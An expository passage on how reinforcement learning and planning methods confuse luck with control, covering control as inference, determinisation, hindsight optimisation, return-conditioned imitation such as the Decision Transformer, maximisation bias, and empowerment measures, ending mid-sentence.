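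An observer can't infer $\beta$ from behaviour alone, and so has to know the utilities before drawing conclusions about optimism or control. A node with utilities 0 and 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 has the same value and final probabilities as a node with utilities 12.4 and 2.4 and a $\beta$ of −0.1. Ortega and colleagues note that one can rewrite a cautious agent in a hostile world as an agent that sabotages itself and hopes the environment will save it.

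### Planning by asking what success would look like

Some planning methods give every node the same positive $\beta$, often without the designer intending it. This happens most naturally in control as inference, where planning means computing which actions the agent probably took, given that things went well, rather than searching for actions that lead to high reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account. The approach is appealing because it lets people plan with the many algorithms that statisticians have built for inference.

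The method attaches a yes-or-no variable to each step, where "yes" means the step was optimal. The probability of "yes" is $e^{r(s,a)}$, where $r$ is the reward. Rewards must therefore be 0 or less, which a designer can arrange by subtracting the highest possible reward from each one. The planner then conditions on "yes" at every step. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) stresses that a policy obtained this way is "optimal" only in the sense of that condition, not because it minimises some stated cost.

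Let $w(s)$ be the probability that every step from state $s$ onward is optimal, and $w(s,a)$ the same probability once the agent has taken action $a$. Before any conditioning, the agent picks actions with probabilities $p(a \mid s)$, usually all equal. The rules of probability give

$$w(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,w(s,a), \qquad w(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s').$$

Now take logarithms, and write $V_{\text{soft}}$ for $\log w(s)$ and $Q_{\text{soft}}$ for $\log w(s,a)$:

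$$V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V_{\text{soft}}(s')}$$

The first line is the soft backup over actions, which is Ortega and Braun's choice node with $\beta = 1$. It is close to the ordinary maximum when the differences in value are large. By Bayes' rule, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $p(a \mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)}$.

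If each action has only one possible result, the second line reduces to the reward plus the value of the next state, exactly as in the Bellman equation. If the result is uncertain, the second line applies to the environment's transitions the same operation that the first applies to the agent's actions. The menu and the machine then come out equal. With equal prior probabilities on the three actions, both are worth

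$$\log\frac{e^9+e^3+e^0}{3}\approx 7.9.$$

### A one per cent chance that looks better than a sure thing

The error can reverse a decision. Suppose one action pays 1 for certain, and another pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 0.1. Exact inference values it at

$$\log\bigl(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{10}\bigr)\approx 5.4,$$

well above the sure 1, and the agent takes the gamble about 99 per cent of the time. It would prefer the gamble to the sure 1 even if the chance of winning were 1 in 12,000, although an agent that maximises expected reward needs at least 1 in 10.

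The conditional probabilities are correct. Subtracting 10 from every reward lets us treat the exponentials as probabilities. A sure reward of 1 then counts as optimal with probability $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001, and the gamble with probability about 0.01. So if we knew only that the step had been optimal, the gamble would be about 81 times as likely as the sure reward. It is a mistake to use this ratio to decide which one to choose. Someone who learns that a stranger is very rich might reasonably suspect a lottery win, but this doesn't make buying a ticket a good decision.

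Conditioning on the step being optimal also raises the probability that the gamble was won from 1 per cent to 99.6 per cent. Levine explains this optimism by saying that the agent plans as if it could influence the dynamics, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves them from the truth. In the example, it is as if the agent could raise its chance of winning to 99.6 per cent for a penalty of about 4.56. Subtracting this from the expected reward of 9.96 gives a value of about 5.4.

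Making the agent more decisive doesn't help. Designers often divide the rewards by a temperature $\tau$, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = 1/\tau$, and lower $\tau$ to bring the soft maximum closer to the ordinary one. But if chance and choice nodes share the same $\beta$, lowering $\tau$ also makes the agent more optimistic about luck. At $\tau = 0.1$, the agent values the gamble at about 9.5.

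The optimism here comes from the choice of method, and nobody decided that the agent should like risk. A positive $\beta$ at the chance nodes would describe the preferences of an agent that did like risk.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction keeps the soft choice but takes away the imagined influence over chance. The planner no longer computes the exact conditional distribution over histories. It looks for the closest approximation among the distributions that the agent could actually produce, which have the form

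$$q = p(s_1)\;\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\;P(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\;\pi(a_2\mid s_2)\;P(s_3\mid s_2,a_2)\cdots$$

Only $\pi$ is free to vary, because the starting state and the transitions keep their true probabilities. Statisticians call a search of this kind variational inference. It rests on a lower bound that follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

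$$\log w(s_1)\;\ge\; E_{q}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{p(a_t\mid s_t)}\Bigr].$$

The true transition probabilities appear both in the model and in $q$, so they cancel. Maximising the right-hand side by working backwards leaves the soft backup over actions as it was, but changes the line for transitions to

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s').$$

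This is the soft Bellman backup. In Ortega and Braun's terms, $\beta$ is still 1 at the choice nodes but is now 0 at the chance nodes. The machine is worth 4 again, and the menu is still worth 7.9. The gamble is worth 0.1, and the agent takes it about 29 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature now has the effect the designer wants. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent takes the gamble about once in 8,000 choices, and the menu is worth 8.9.

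The correction creates its own problem. Most versions leave out the prior $p(a \mid s)$, so the agent gets a bonus for every random choice, which is why the approach is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The bonus is not reward, though there can be good reasons to want a random policy. In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) gives an example in which an agent can stop and collect a reward of 1, or take an action that gives no reward and has an even chance of ending the process or returning the agent to the same state. No policy can collect more than 1. Yet the soft value of the state is about 1.6, and the agent stops only 55 per cent of the time, because returning lets it choose at random again and get another bonus.

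Tolpin proposes inferring a whole deterministic policy instead of a history. Each policy gets a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. This averages over chance before taking the exponential, which would otherwise exaggerate the effect of chance. In the example, the policy that stops gets a probability of 73 per cent. For a single choice like the gamble, the method agrees with Levine's correction.

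Tolpin's algorithm estimates returns from simulated runs, so luck could again affect the results. To prevent this, the algorithm gives all the policies in a batch the same random outcomes. If two policies take the same action in the same state on the same visit, they reach the same next state. Tolpin tested this on a small slippery grid with a swamp next to the starting square. With shared outcomes, the inferred policy mostly stepped away from the swamp first, but when outcomes were drawn separately for each policy, it often took the shorter, riskier path to the goal.

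### Leaving room to react

A planner can also make the opposite mistake of treating its own later choices as if it had already made them. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, distinguish a policy from a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions. In the earlier example, there are two equally likely states, and A pays 10 in one while B pays 10 in the other. If the agent sees the state before choosing, the best policy is worth 10, but the best plan is worth only 5 because it fixes the choice in advance.

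*What type of inference is planning?* (2024) compares how several standard kinds of inference treat chance and choice. One of them averages over what the environment might do and then finds the single most promising sequence of actions. This is as good as true planning when the dynamics are deterministic, since there is nothing to react to, but when they are stochastic it would be optimal only for an agent that couldn't observe anything along the way. Nuijten and colleagues describe the paper's remedy as adding an entropy term for the noise that the agent can't control, which turns the inference into ordinary maximisation of expected reward. Their own method also infers a policy, and it did better than plan-based methods in a maze with random transitions.

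Exact inference treats the outcome of a lottery as if the agent could choose it, while a fixed plan treats a later choice as if chance would decide it. A sound calculation of value has to avoid both errors. A planner may still make either one even if it passes a test in a deterministic environment.

### Unknown facts are not coin tosses

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises an objection that holding the dynamics fixed doesn't answer. It argues that the framework ignores epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about fixed facts that the agent could learn) and that its algorithms can therefore fail at very simple tasks.

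Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, illustrate the failure with a chain of states. At each state the agent can leave for a reward of 0 or move right for a tiny negative reward. The last state either always gives +1 or always gives −1. The agent considers these equally likely, and a single visit to the last state would show which is true.

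A soft agent uses the average reward at the end, which is 0, so moving right and leaving look almost equally good. It chooses between them with roughly equal probability at every state, so when the end is ten moves away, it gets there about once in 1,000 attempts. Thompson sampling, an older method, picks one hypothesis at random at the start of each attempt and acts on it throughout, so it reaches the end in two attempts on average. The best possible agent goes straight to the end on its first attempt.

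The average of 0 would be the right value if the environment tossed a new coin for the reward on every visit, because there would be nothing to learn. But the reward here is the same on every visit, so an agent with ten attempts can visit once and return only if the reward was +1. Ignoring the small fees, this strategy is worth 4.5 on average, because the agent is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 1. The Bellman equation gives this answer without any optimism, provided the state includes the agent's beliefs. The objection is therefore strongest against planners that leave beliefs out of the state. Including them is often impractical, though, and Ortega and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm is known for solving an unknown MDP exactly.

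Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward exploration that need less computation. Tarbouriech and colleagues propose VAPOR, which approximates the probability that the best policy would visit each state and take each action there. It sets the amount of optimism separately for each state-action pair, and in the chain it reaches the end on its first attempt. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a second yes-or-no variable for whether the agent is uncertain. When the agent is uncertain, its uncertainty serves as a reward for exploring, and as it grows confident it relies more on what it has learned.

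K-learning, the remedy that *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* recommends, brings back the exponential formula that made exact inference so reckless. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) describes an agent with the risk-seeking utility

$$u_\tau(x)=\tau\bigl(e^{x/\tau}-1\bigr),$$

which it applies to its uncertainty about the unknown parameters of the MDP. With $\tau = 1$, an unknown reward of +1 or −1 is as good as a sure 0.43, enough to draw the agent down the chain if the fees are small. Once it has seen the reward, there is no uncertainty left to be optimistic about. If the agent applied the same utility to a reward that the environment decided by a new coin toss each time, the bonus would never fade, and the agent would keep paying to reach a state worth nothing on average.

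## Planning methods that mistake luck for control

The formula behind control as inference makes it overvalue chance, but planners also mistake luck for control in more ordinary ways. Some simplify the environment so much that random outcomes look like choices. Others imitate past successes, including the lucky ones, or rely on their own estimates when these happen to be too high.

### Turning dice into actions

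Solving a large MDP exactly can take too long to be practical, while planners for deterministic problems are often very fast. Determinisation exploits that speed by replacing a problem that involves chance with one that doesn't. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a well-known planner that works this way. The planner discards the probabilities, finds a plan, follows it until something unexpected happens, and then plans again from the new state.

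One of the two versions of FF-Replan keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. It therefore treats a ten-step plan as risk-free even if every step has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, which leaves the plan only about a 35 per cent chance of success.

The other version turns every possible outcome into an action of its own. The prize machine's single action, "wait", would become "wait and get a", "wait and get b" and "wait and get c". A planner that maximised utility in this altered problem would pick "wait and get a" and value the machine at 9, the same as the menu. The planner can even choose a failure as an action. In one block-stacking problem, moving a block to the table normally takes two actions, but a failed attempt to pick up the block also leaves it on the table, so the planner can save a step by choosing the failed attempt.

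Despite this, FF-Replan won the first international probabilistic planning competition, in 2004. It didn't officially enter the next one, in 2006, but when Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems, it did better than the winner in eight of the nine sets. It did well because many of the problems let a planner recover easily from failures. If a dropped block can be picked up again, a planner that wrongly counts on success loses only a little time.

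FF-Replan did much worse on problems where a mistake could make the goal unreachable. Both versions failed most of their attempts at the 2004 problems with such dead ends, including one where blocks can explode. The planners that reasoned about probabilities often failed on these too, and only the all-outcomes version had any success on the exploding blocks. It did better on the exploding blocks of 2006, but Yoon and colleagues found that those problems were easier because the risk of an explosion mattered less.

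The all-outcomes version guarantees only that each action it picks begins some plan with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal, and it does not distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a certainty.

### Knowing the future in every simulation

Hindsight optimisation takes the probabilities of outcomes into account. It randomly samples many possible futures, fixing the outcome of every chance event in each one, then finds the best plan for each future and averages the results. A gamble with a 0.01 probability of a reward of 10 wins in about one future in 100, so this method correctly values it at 0.1, whereas all-outcomes determinisation would value it at 10.

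The problem arises when the agent has to choose before it learns the outcome of a chance event. Suppose it can take a sure prize worth 7, or pick one of two sealed envelopes. One envelope contains a prize worth 10 and the other is empty. In every simulated future the planner knows which envelope is full, so it always picks the right one, and the average is 10. The real agent doesn't know, so picking an envelope is worth only 5.

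Hindsight optimisation finds the best plan for each possible future and averages the results. The agent must choose one policy without knowing which future will occur, so the most it can expect is the best average that a single policy achieves. As with the value of waiting, the hindsight average is never below this, and the difference is the value of perfect information, which the agent won't have.

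An overestimate can still be useful if the planner treats it as an upper bound. If the sure prize were worth 11, the bound of 10 would rule out the envelopes without further calculation. If the sure prize were worth 4, the planner would correctly pick an envelope, though for the wrong reason. The planner chooses wrongly only when the sure prize is worth between 5 and 10. The bound is exact if one policy is best in every future, or if the agent will see the outcome before it chooses.

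Upper bounds can also guide a more careful search by showing which branches might still contain a better plan than the best so far. Hindsight optimisation can do well even as a planner on its own. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) found in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* that it beat FF-Replan on many problems, though they also give examples where it goes wrong.

Hindsight optimisation also places no value on gathering information. Suppose the agent can pay 1 for a hint that identifies the full envelope 85 per cent of the time. Buying the hint is worth 8.5 − 1 = 7.5 on average, which makes it the best plan. But hindsight optimisation values it at 9, compared with 10 for picking an envelope at once, because it plans each simulation as if the agent already knew which envelope was full, so the hint only adds a cost. The planner therefore skips the hint and gets 5 on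 average.

One fix is to evaluate each policy across all the simulated futures before picking the best policy. "Always pick the left envelope" and "always pick the right envelope" then both average 5. Tolpin's shared random outcomes, described earlier, follow the same principle. But there may be far too many policies to test one by one, so most planners search a tree instead.

### Search with chance nodes

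Expectimax applies backward induction to a limited number of moves ahead and uses an estimated value wherever the search stops. It gives the correct values, 4 for the machine and 0.1 for the gamble.

A tree with chance nodes can still give the wrong value. If the chance node for which envelope is full comes before the agent's choice, expectimax also returns 10. It returns the correct value, 5, only if the agent must make the same choice in both branches or if the chance node comes after the choice. The nodes have to be ordered by when the agent learns each outcome, which may be later than when the outcome was settled. For example, shuffling fixes the order of a deck, but the player doesn't know the next card until it is drawn.

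The other difficulty is the size of the tree. Two dice can produce 21 distinct rolls, and a backgammon player has about 20 legal moves for each. Three moves with two rolls between them already lead to about 3.5 million positions (20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20).

Antonoglou and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, combine chance nodes with a more selective search. Their program, Stochastic MuZero, extends MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of the environment but expects only one result from each action. As co-author Julian Schrittwieser (2022) explains in a blog post of the same title, the new program divides each step in two:

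- The agent's action leads with certainty to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after the player has moved but before the next roll.
- A chance event then leads from the afterstate to the next state.

The program has no built-in description of the dice. During training, one part of the model assigns a code to what happened next, and another part learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. During planning, the program explores promising actions more often than others at a choice node. But at a chance node it always samples outcomes according to their predicted probabilities, so it can't steer the search towards a lucky roll.

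In backgammon, the model learned to predict 21 outcomes, matching the 21 distinct dice rolls, and the program beat GNU Backgammon at its "Grandmaster" setting while examining far fewer positions. In Go, which has no dice, the model learned to predict a single outcome for every action, and the program played as well as MuZero. In 2048, a puzzle where new tiles appear at random, it played much better than MuZero.

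### Copying the lucky gamblers

A program can also treat luck as skill without doing any search. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from records of past behaviour and can't try actions out. One popular approach is to train a neural network to predict which action someone took, given the state and the total reward they went on to collect. To use the network, one sets a high total reward as the target and follows the network's predictions, subtracting each reward from the target as it comes in. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021, which uses the same kind of network as large language models. Rawat notes that a much smaller and simpler network does about as well on most of the standard tasks, which suggests that the method depends on setting a target reward and not on the type of network.

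Those standard tasks are mostly deterministic or nearly so. If a sequence of actions earned a high return once, repeating it will earn the same return, but this may not happen when chance affects the outcome.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the failure with a choice between three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the third is a gamble with an even worse average. The records come from a player who picked all three equally often. Among the rounds that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the first gamble. A network trained on these records and asked for a return of 1 will reproduce those proportions, which gives an average of

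$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

More data would only make the network's estimates of the same proportions more precise. The gamble never loses among the successes, so the network cannot learn from them what is wrong with the gamble.

### When asking for an outcome works

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when this kind of imitation succeeds. Each recorded trajectory gets a label $z$, such as its return, and the network learns to predict actions from the label and the history so far. With unlimited data, asking for $z$ reliably produces $z$ exactly when

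$$P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z) = P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The label must not help someone who knows the earlier states and actions predict the next state. It may reveal what the agent did but not how lucky it was. The return breaks this rule in the gambling example. A player who took the first gamble had an even chance of winning, but one who took it and ended with a return of 1 certainly won.

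The network also needs a memory of its past actions. Paster and colleagues first stated the result for policies that depend only on the current state, but *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. For example, an agent might choose left or right twice, with no chance involved, and one label might cover the trajectories left–left and right–right. Under that label, each direction appears half the time at each step, so a policy without memory learns to pick at random both times. Half the time it produces left–right or right–left, neither of which has that label. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem and report that policies without memory still work well in practice.

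Their method, ESPER, looks for labels that meet the condition. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises any that help to predict what the environment does next.
2. Each trajectory gets the average return of its cluster as its new label.
3. An ordinary network learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

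In the gambling example, a suitable clustering groups rounds by action. Only the safe action then has the label 1, so asking for 1 always produces the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling problem and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. Half the records come from a player who stacks pieces on the right and hopes the opponent won't block, and the other half from a nearly perfect player. In a shortened version of 2048, the player wins by making a tile worth 128. They also tested conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method that estimates the values of actions and deliberately keeps those estimates low. The best possible average score in each task is 1:

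| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (or at most 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues give two conflicting figures for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four. The lower one is more plausible, because a simpler network that also aimed for a given return scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than both figures. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did barely better when trained on all the records than on 5 per cent of them, as the theory predicts.

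ESPER needs a good enough model of the environment to identify luck, and its training can be unstable. Another problem, raised by Yang and colleagues, is that two very different behaviours can have the same average return. If half the drivers in the records pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with equal success, a network given only the average return may mix the two behaviours and hit the obstacle.

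### Separating what the agent controls

Yang and colleagues' own method is called dichotomy of control, after the Stoic advice to distinguish what one can change from what one can't. In their opening example, one action returns 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always returns 10. A network given the highest return in the records, 100, as its target always takes the gamble, which returns 1 on average.

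The method learns a label for each trajectory, with the constraint that the label must not add information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and latest action provide. This constraint also covers random rewards, which Paster and colleagues' condition does not. To act, the program draws many possible labels, estimates the average return for each, and follows the label with the highest estimate. If the constraint holds and the estimates are exact, the program's actual average return equals the estimate for the label it follows.

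The simplest test is a choice between two slot machines. The better one pays out with probability 1 − $p$ and the worse one with probability $p$, but the player in the records used the better machine only a fraction $p$ of the time. With $p$ = 0.1, the records contain about as many wins on one machine as on the other (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.9 × 0.1). A network that imitates the winning plays therefore uses both machines equally often and wins half the time. Dichotomy of control came close to the best possible win rate (90 per cent when $p$ = 0.1) for all the values of $p$ that Yang and colleagues tried.

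Another test used FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. When the records came from a fairly good player, dichotomy of control and the Decision Transformer did about equally well. When half of the recorded player's actions were random, dichotomy of control did better at every level of slipperiness, and at 70 per cent the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation. With simulated robots whose movements included random noise, dichotomy of control generally beat the Decision Transformer, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. But dichotomy of control can't reliably combine the good parts of several mediocre trajectories into a better one, which methods based on the Bellman equation are designed to do.

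### Is it safe to imitate success?

Developers now commonly train language models by copying successes. They generate many answers, keep the ones that turn out well, and train the model on those. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, examines what this procedure optimises and reaches a more favourable conclusion than the gambling example suggests.

Consider a single choice. An agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a)$ and then succeeds with probability $Q(a)$. After training on the successes alone, it takes $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)$, and its new success rate is

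$$\frac{\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^2}{\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,Q(a)}.$$

The new rate is never lower than the old rate, because the average of the squares is at least the square of the average. In the slot machine example, imitating the wins raises the success rate from 18 to 50 per cent, a large improvement but still far below the optimal 90. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate in an MDP either, even when luck played a part in them.

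Imitation can fail by hardly changing the policy. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the agent initially chooses each equally often, one round of imitation closes only 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy. Russo shows that the relative improvement at each state equals a measure of how much the policy has changed, so a developer can detect this failure without testing the new policy.

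The guarantee applies when the agent's goal is to succeed more often, but not when its goal is a high average return and success means a return above some threshold. Russo's remedy is to scale returns to between 0 and 1 and count each trajectory as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In Yang and colleagues' example, the sure 10 then counts as a success 10 per cent of the time and the gamble 1 per cent of the time. An agent that starts by choosing each equally often takes the sure 10 about 91 per cent of the time after one round of imitation, and 99 per cent after a second round with new data. If only returns above 50 count as successes, it takes the gamble every time.

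Moderate thresholds can still work better than Russo's remedy. In another of Russo's examples, 99 slot machines usually pay close to 0 or 1, averaging 0.5, while one machine reliably pays about 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 picks out the reliable machine well, because it pays more than that about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a typical volatile machine. At a threshold of 0.99, the volatile machine ranks higher because it exceeds the threshold about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.5 per cent for the reliable one.

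Programs that are simply given a high target return therefore still have this problem. Rawat's 2026 survey still describes them as favouring actions with a good best case over actions with a good average. In games with opponents, a high return may also mean only that the other player was weak. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier variant of the Decision Transformer that addresses this by targeting a good worst-case return, but the variant's worst-case values are accurate only in deterministic environments. Russo's result offers a solution in principle, but it assumes exact imitation and largely leaves open what happens with limited data.

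### Ten worthless options

Even a planner that handles every chance node correctly can overvalue a menu if it has to estimate the value of each option. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages about 1.54 even though the option is worth 0.

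This is called maximisation bias, and it grows with the number of options on the menu. The highest estimate is expected to be about 0.56 for two options and 2.51 for a hundred. A lottery over the same ten options doesn't have this problem, because the errors tend to cancel out when the planner averages them. So the planner would turn down a sure prize worth 1 to keep the menu, but not to keep the lottery, although the menu and the lottery are both worth 0.

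The same 1.54 can also be real. If the ten options truly vary in value by that much, and the agent will see the true values before it chooses, the menu is worth 1.54. The calculation gives the same number when only the estimates vary, but the gain is then not real.

In a problem with many steps, the bias accumulates. If every reward in an MDP is 0, every state's true value is also 0. But if every state offers ten actions and each application of the Bellman equation adds new errors of the same size, the average estimated value $V$ settles where $V = \gamma V + 1.54$. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 15.4.

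Double estimation removes the upward bias by using separate data to choose an option and to estimate its value. The planner makes two independent sets of estimates, picks the option with the highest estimate in one set, and takes its value from the other. Because luck in one set doesn't carry over to the other, the estimated value of the option chosen from the ten worthless ones is 0 on average. Hado van Hasselt used this idea in double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm he introduced in 2010.

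Double estimation can underestimate the value of the best option. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, with the same errors as before. The higher of the two single estimates averages 1.20, which is too high. The planner picks the better option only 76 per cent of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76, which is also what the agent will get on average by choosing this way.

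Splitting the data makes the estimates from each half noisier. If the errors above came from using all the data, a planner that chose with only half of it would pick the better option 69 per cent of the time. The planner could instead use all the data and pull each estimate towards what it expected beforehand, which also corrects the bias if those expectations were reasonable.

### How to value an option in a plan

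To work out what a retained option is worth, a planner can go through the tree as follows:

1. Establish who selects each branch. Take a maximum only where the agent, or someone who will act on its preferences, can make the branch happen. Everywhere else, use the probabilities.
2. Write down what the agent will know when it chooses. If it can't tell two situations apart, it must make the same choice in both. If the values are estimates, don't value the winning option with the same data that selected it.
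3. Subtract the cost of keeping the option, including fees, delay and the effort of deciding, and compare the result with the best thing available now.

The agent chooses which envelope to open, but chance has already decided which one is full. Without the hint, the agent can't tell which is full, so choosing an envelope is worth 5, less than the sure prize of 7. With the hint, choosing an envelope is worth 8.5 before the fee. The agent should therefore buy the hint if it costs less than 1.5, and otherwise take the sure prize.

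## Measures of how many options a state keeps open

Finding the best item on a menu requires knowing what the agent wants, which someone designing a robot for tasks not yet chosen doesn't know. Researchers in physics, robotics and neuroscience have therefore tried to measure, without specifying a goal, how much a situation leaves open. Their measures differ most in how they treat randomness, because a state can lead to many outcomes without letting the agent choose between them.

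Two imaginary rooms show the disagreement. Each has two buttons, and pressing either one moves the agent to a new state, where it stays. In the quiet room, the left button always leads to one state and the right button to another. In the noisy room, either button sends the agent to one of the same eight states, each with probability 1/8.

### Path entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

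$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and $n$ equally likely outcomes have $\log_2 n$ bits. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, its next state has an entropy of 1 bit in the quiet room and 3 bits in the noisy room.

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a theory of intelligent behaviour based on the entropy of whole paths. From a starting point $x$, a system might follow many different paths over the next $\tau$ seconds. The causal path entropy is the entropy of those paths, and the causal entropic force pushes the system in the direction where it rises fastest:

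$$S(x,\tau) = -\sum_{\text{paths}} P(\text{path}\mid x)\,\log P(\text{path}\mid x), \qquad F(x) = T\,\nabla_x S(x,\tau).$$

The "temperature" $T$ sets the strength of the force. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a simulation in which the force moves a cart to keep a pole hinged to it upright. An upright pole can fall to either side, so more futures are open than when it hangs down. Other simulations involved a particle in a box, a puzzle that required a tool, and a task for two cooperating agents.

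Path entropy does not distinguish between paths the agent chose and paths that happened to it. It therefore ranks the noisy room (3 bits) above the quiet one (1 bit), although the agent cannot influence anything in the noisy room.

The ranking makes more sense if every branch is a choice. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) gives each available future path the same probability, which is the assignment with the highest entropy. The probability of taking a branch now is then proportional to the number of paths beyond it. If turning left leaves three paths and turning right leaves one, the agent turns left three quarters of the time. This shows a preference for flexibility if the agent will choose among the later branches, but if those branches are random, the agent is treating outcomes it can't control as options.

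Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, doubts that path entropy explains the simulations at all. When the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. Suppose each step consists of a predictable movement plus bell-shaped noise with variance $\nu$. In one dimension, measured with natural logarithms, its entropy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\nu) + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

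If the noise is the same everywhere, path entropy doesn't depend on the position $x$, because the predictable part of the movement shifts the bell curve without widening it. The entropy's slope is then zero, so there is no force. Kappen points out that the noise was the same everywhere in all the 2013 examples. Elastic walls don't change the result, because a bounce only mirrors the path. Variables that the model leaves out could change it, which might explain the tool puzzle and the cooperation task, but not the pole or the particle. In continuous time, path entropy is infinite. Kappen shows that one can measure it relative to a reference motion instead, but Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify one.

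This is a serious problem for the physical simulations, but it doesn't affect models where the number of possible moves varies. Someone wandering at random on a grid has four moves in the middle (2 bits) and two in a corner (1 bit), so path entropy favours the middle. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that estimate the path entropy where they are and move towards higher values. Populations of these agents organise themselves into spatial patterns.

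### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much control an agent has. It treats the agent's actions as messages and the later states as what a receiver sees. The question is how much the receiver could learn about the actions, if the agent chose them to make this as easy as possible:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'), \qquad I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A).$$

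$I(A;S')$ is the mutual information between the action and the later state, and its maximum is the channel capacity. Empowerment excludes environmental randomness by subtracting $H(S'\mid A)$, the entropy that remains once we know the action. The quiet room has 1 − 0 = 1 bit of empowerment, and the noisy room has 3 − 3 = 0 bits.

Most real controls lie somewhere between these extremes. If each button in the quiet room led to the wrong state 10 per cent of the time, the capacity would be

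$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

At an error rate of 50 per cent it would be zero.

The empowerment calculation works only if the modeller correctly separates what the agent selects from what the environment does. Tsiokos (2026) tests this in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* with two simple systems. In one, the state keeps changing but only one action is ever available, and empowerment is correctly zero at every horizon. In the other, an outside schedule determines what happens next, and the agent's actions have no effect. Empowerment is again zero, but it comes out as 1 bit if the modeller treats the schedule as the agent's action.

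Klyubin and colleagues' definition also leaves out the agent's ability to react. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, explain that it fixes a whole sequence of actions in advance and considers only the final observation. A 2011 version by Capdepuy lets the agent follow a policy, so its actions can depend on what it has seen so far. Suppose someone rewires a lamp every morning, so that "up" is equally likely to mean on or off, and a label shows which. A plan fixed before reading the label gives no control over the lamp, so the original measure is 0 bits. Capdepuy's is 1 bit, because the agent can read the label and then turn the lamp on or off as it chooses.

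Abel and colleagues also study influence in the opposite direction, which they call plasticity and define as how much an agent's observations affect its later actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent, and that it can conflict with the agent's own empowerment. In the extreme case where past observations fully determine every action, the actions can't add any information about what comes next.

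### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act in order to keep doing varied things, and seek food or safety only as a means to that. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the value of a state is

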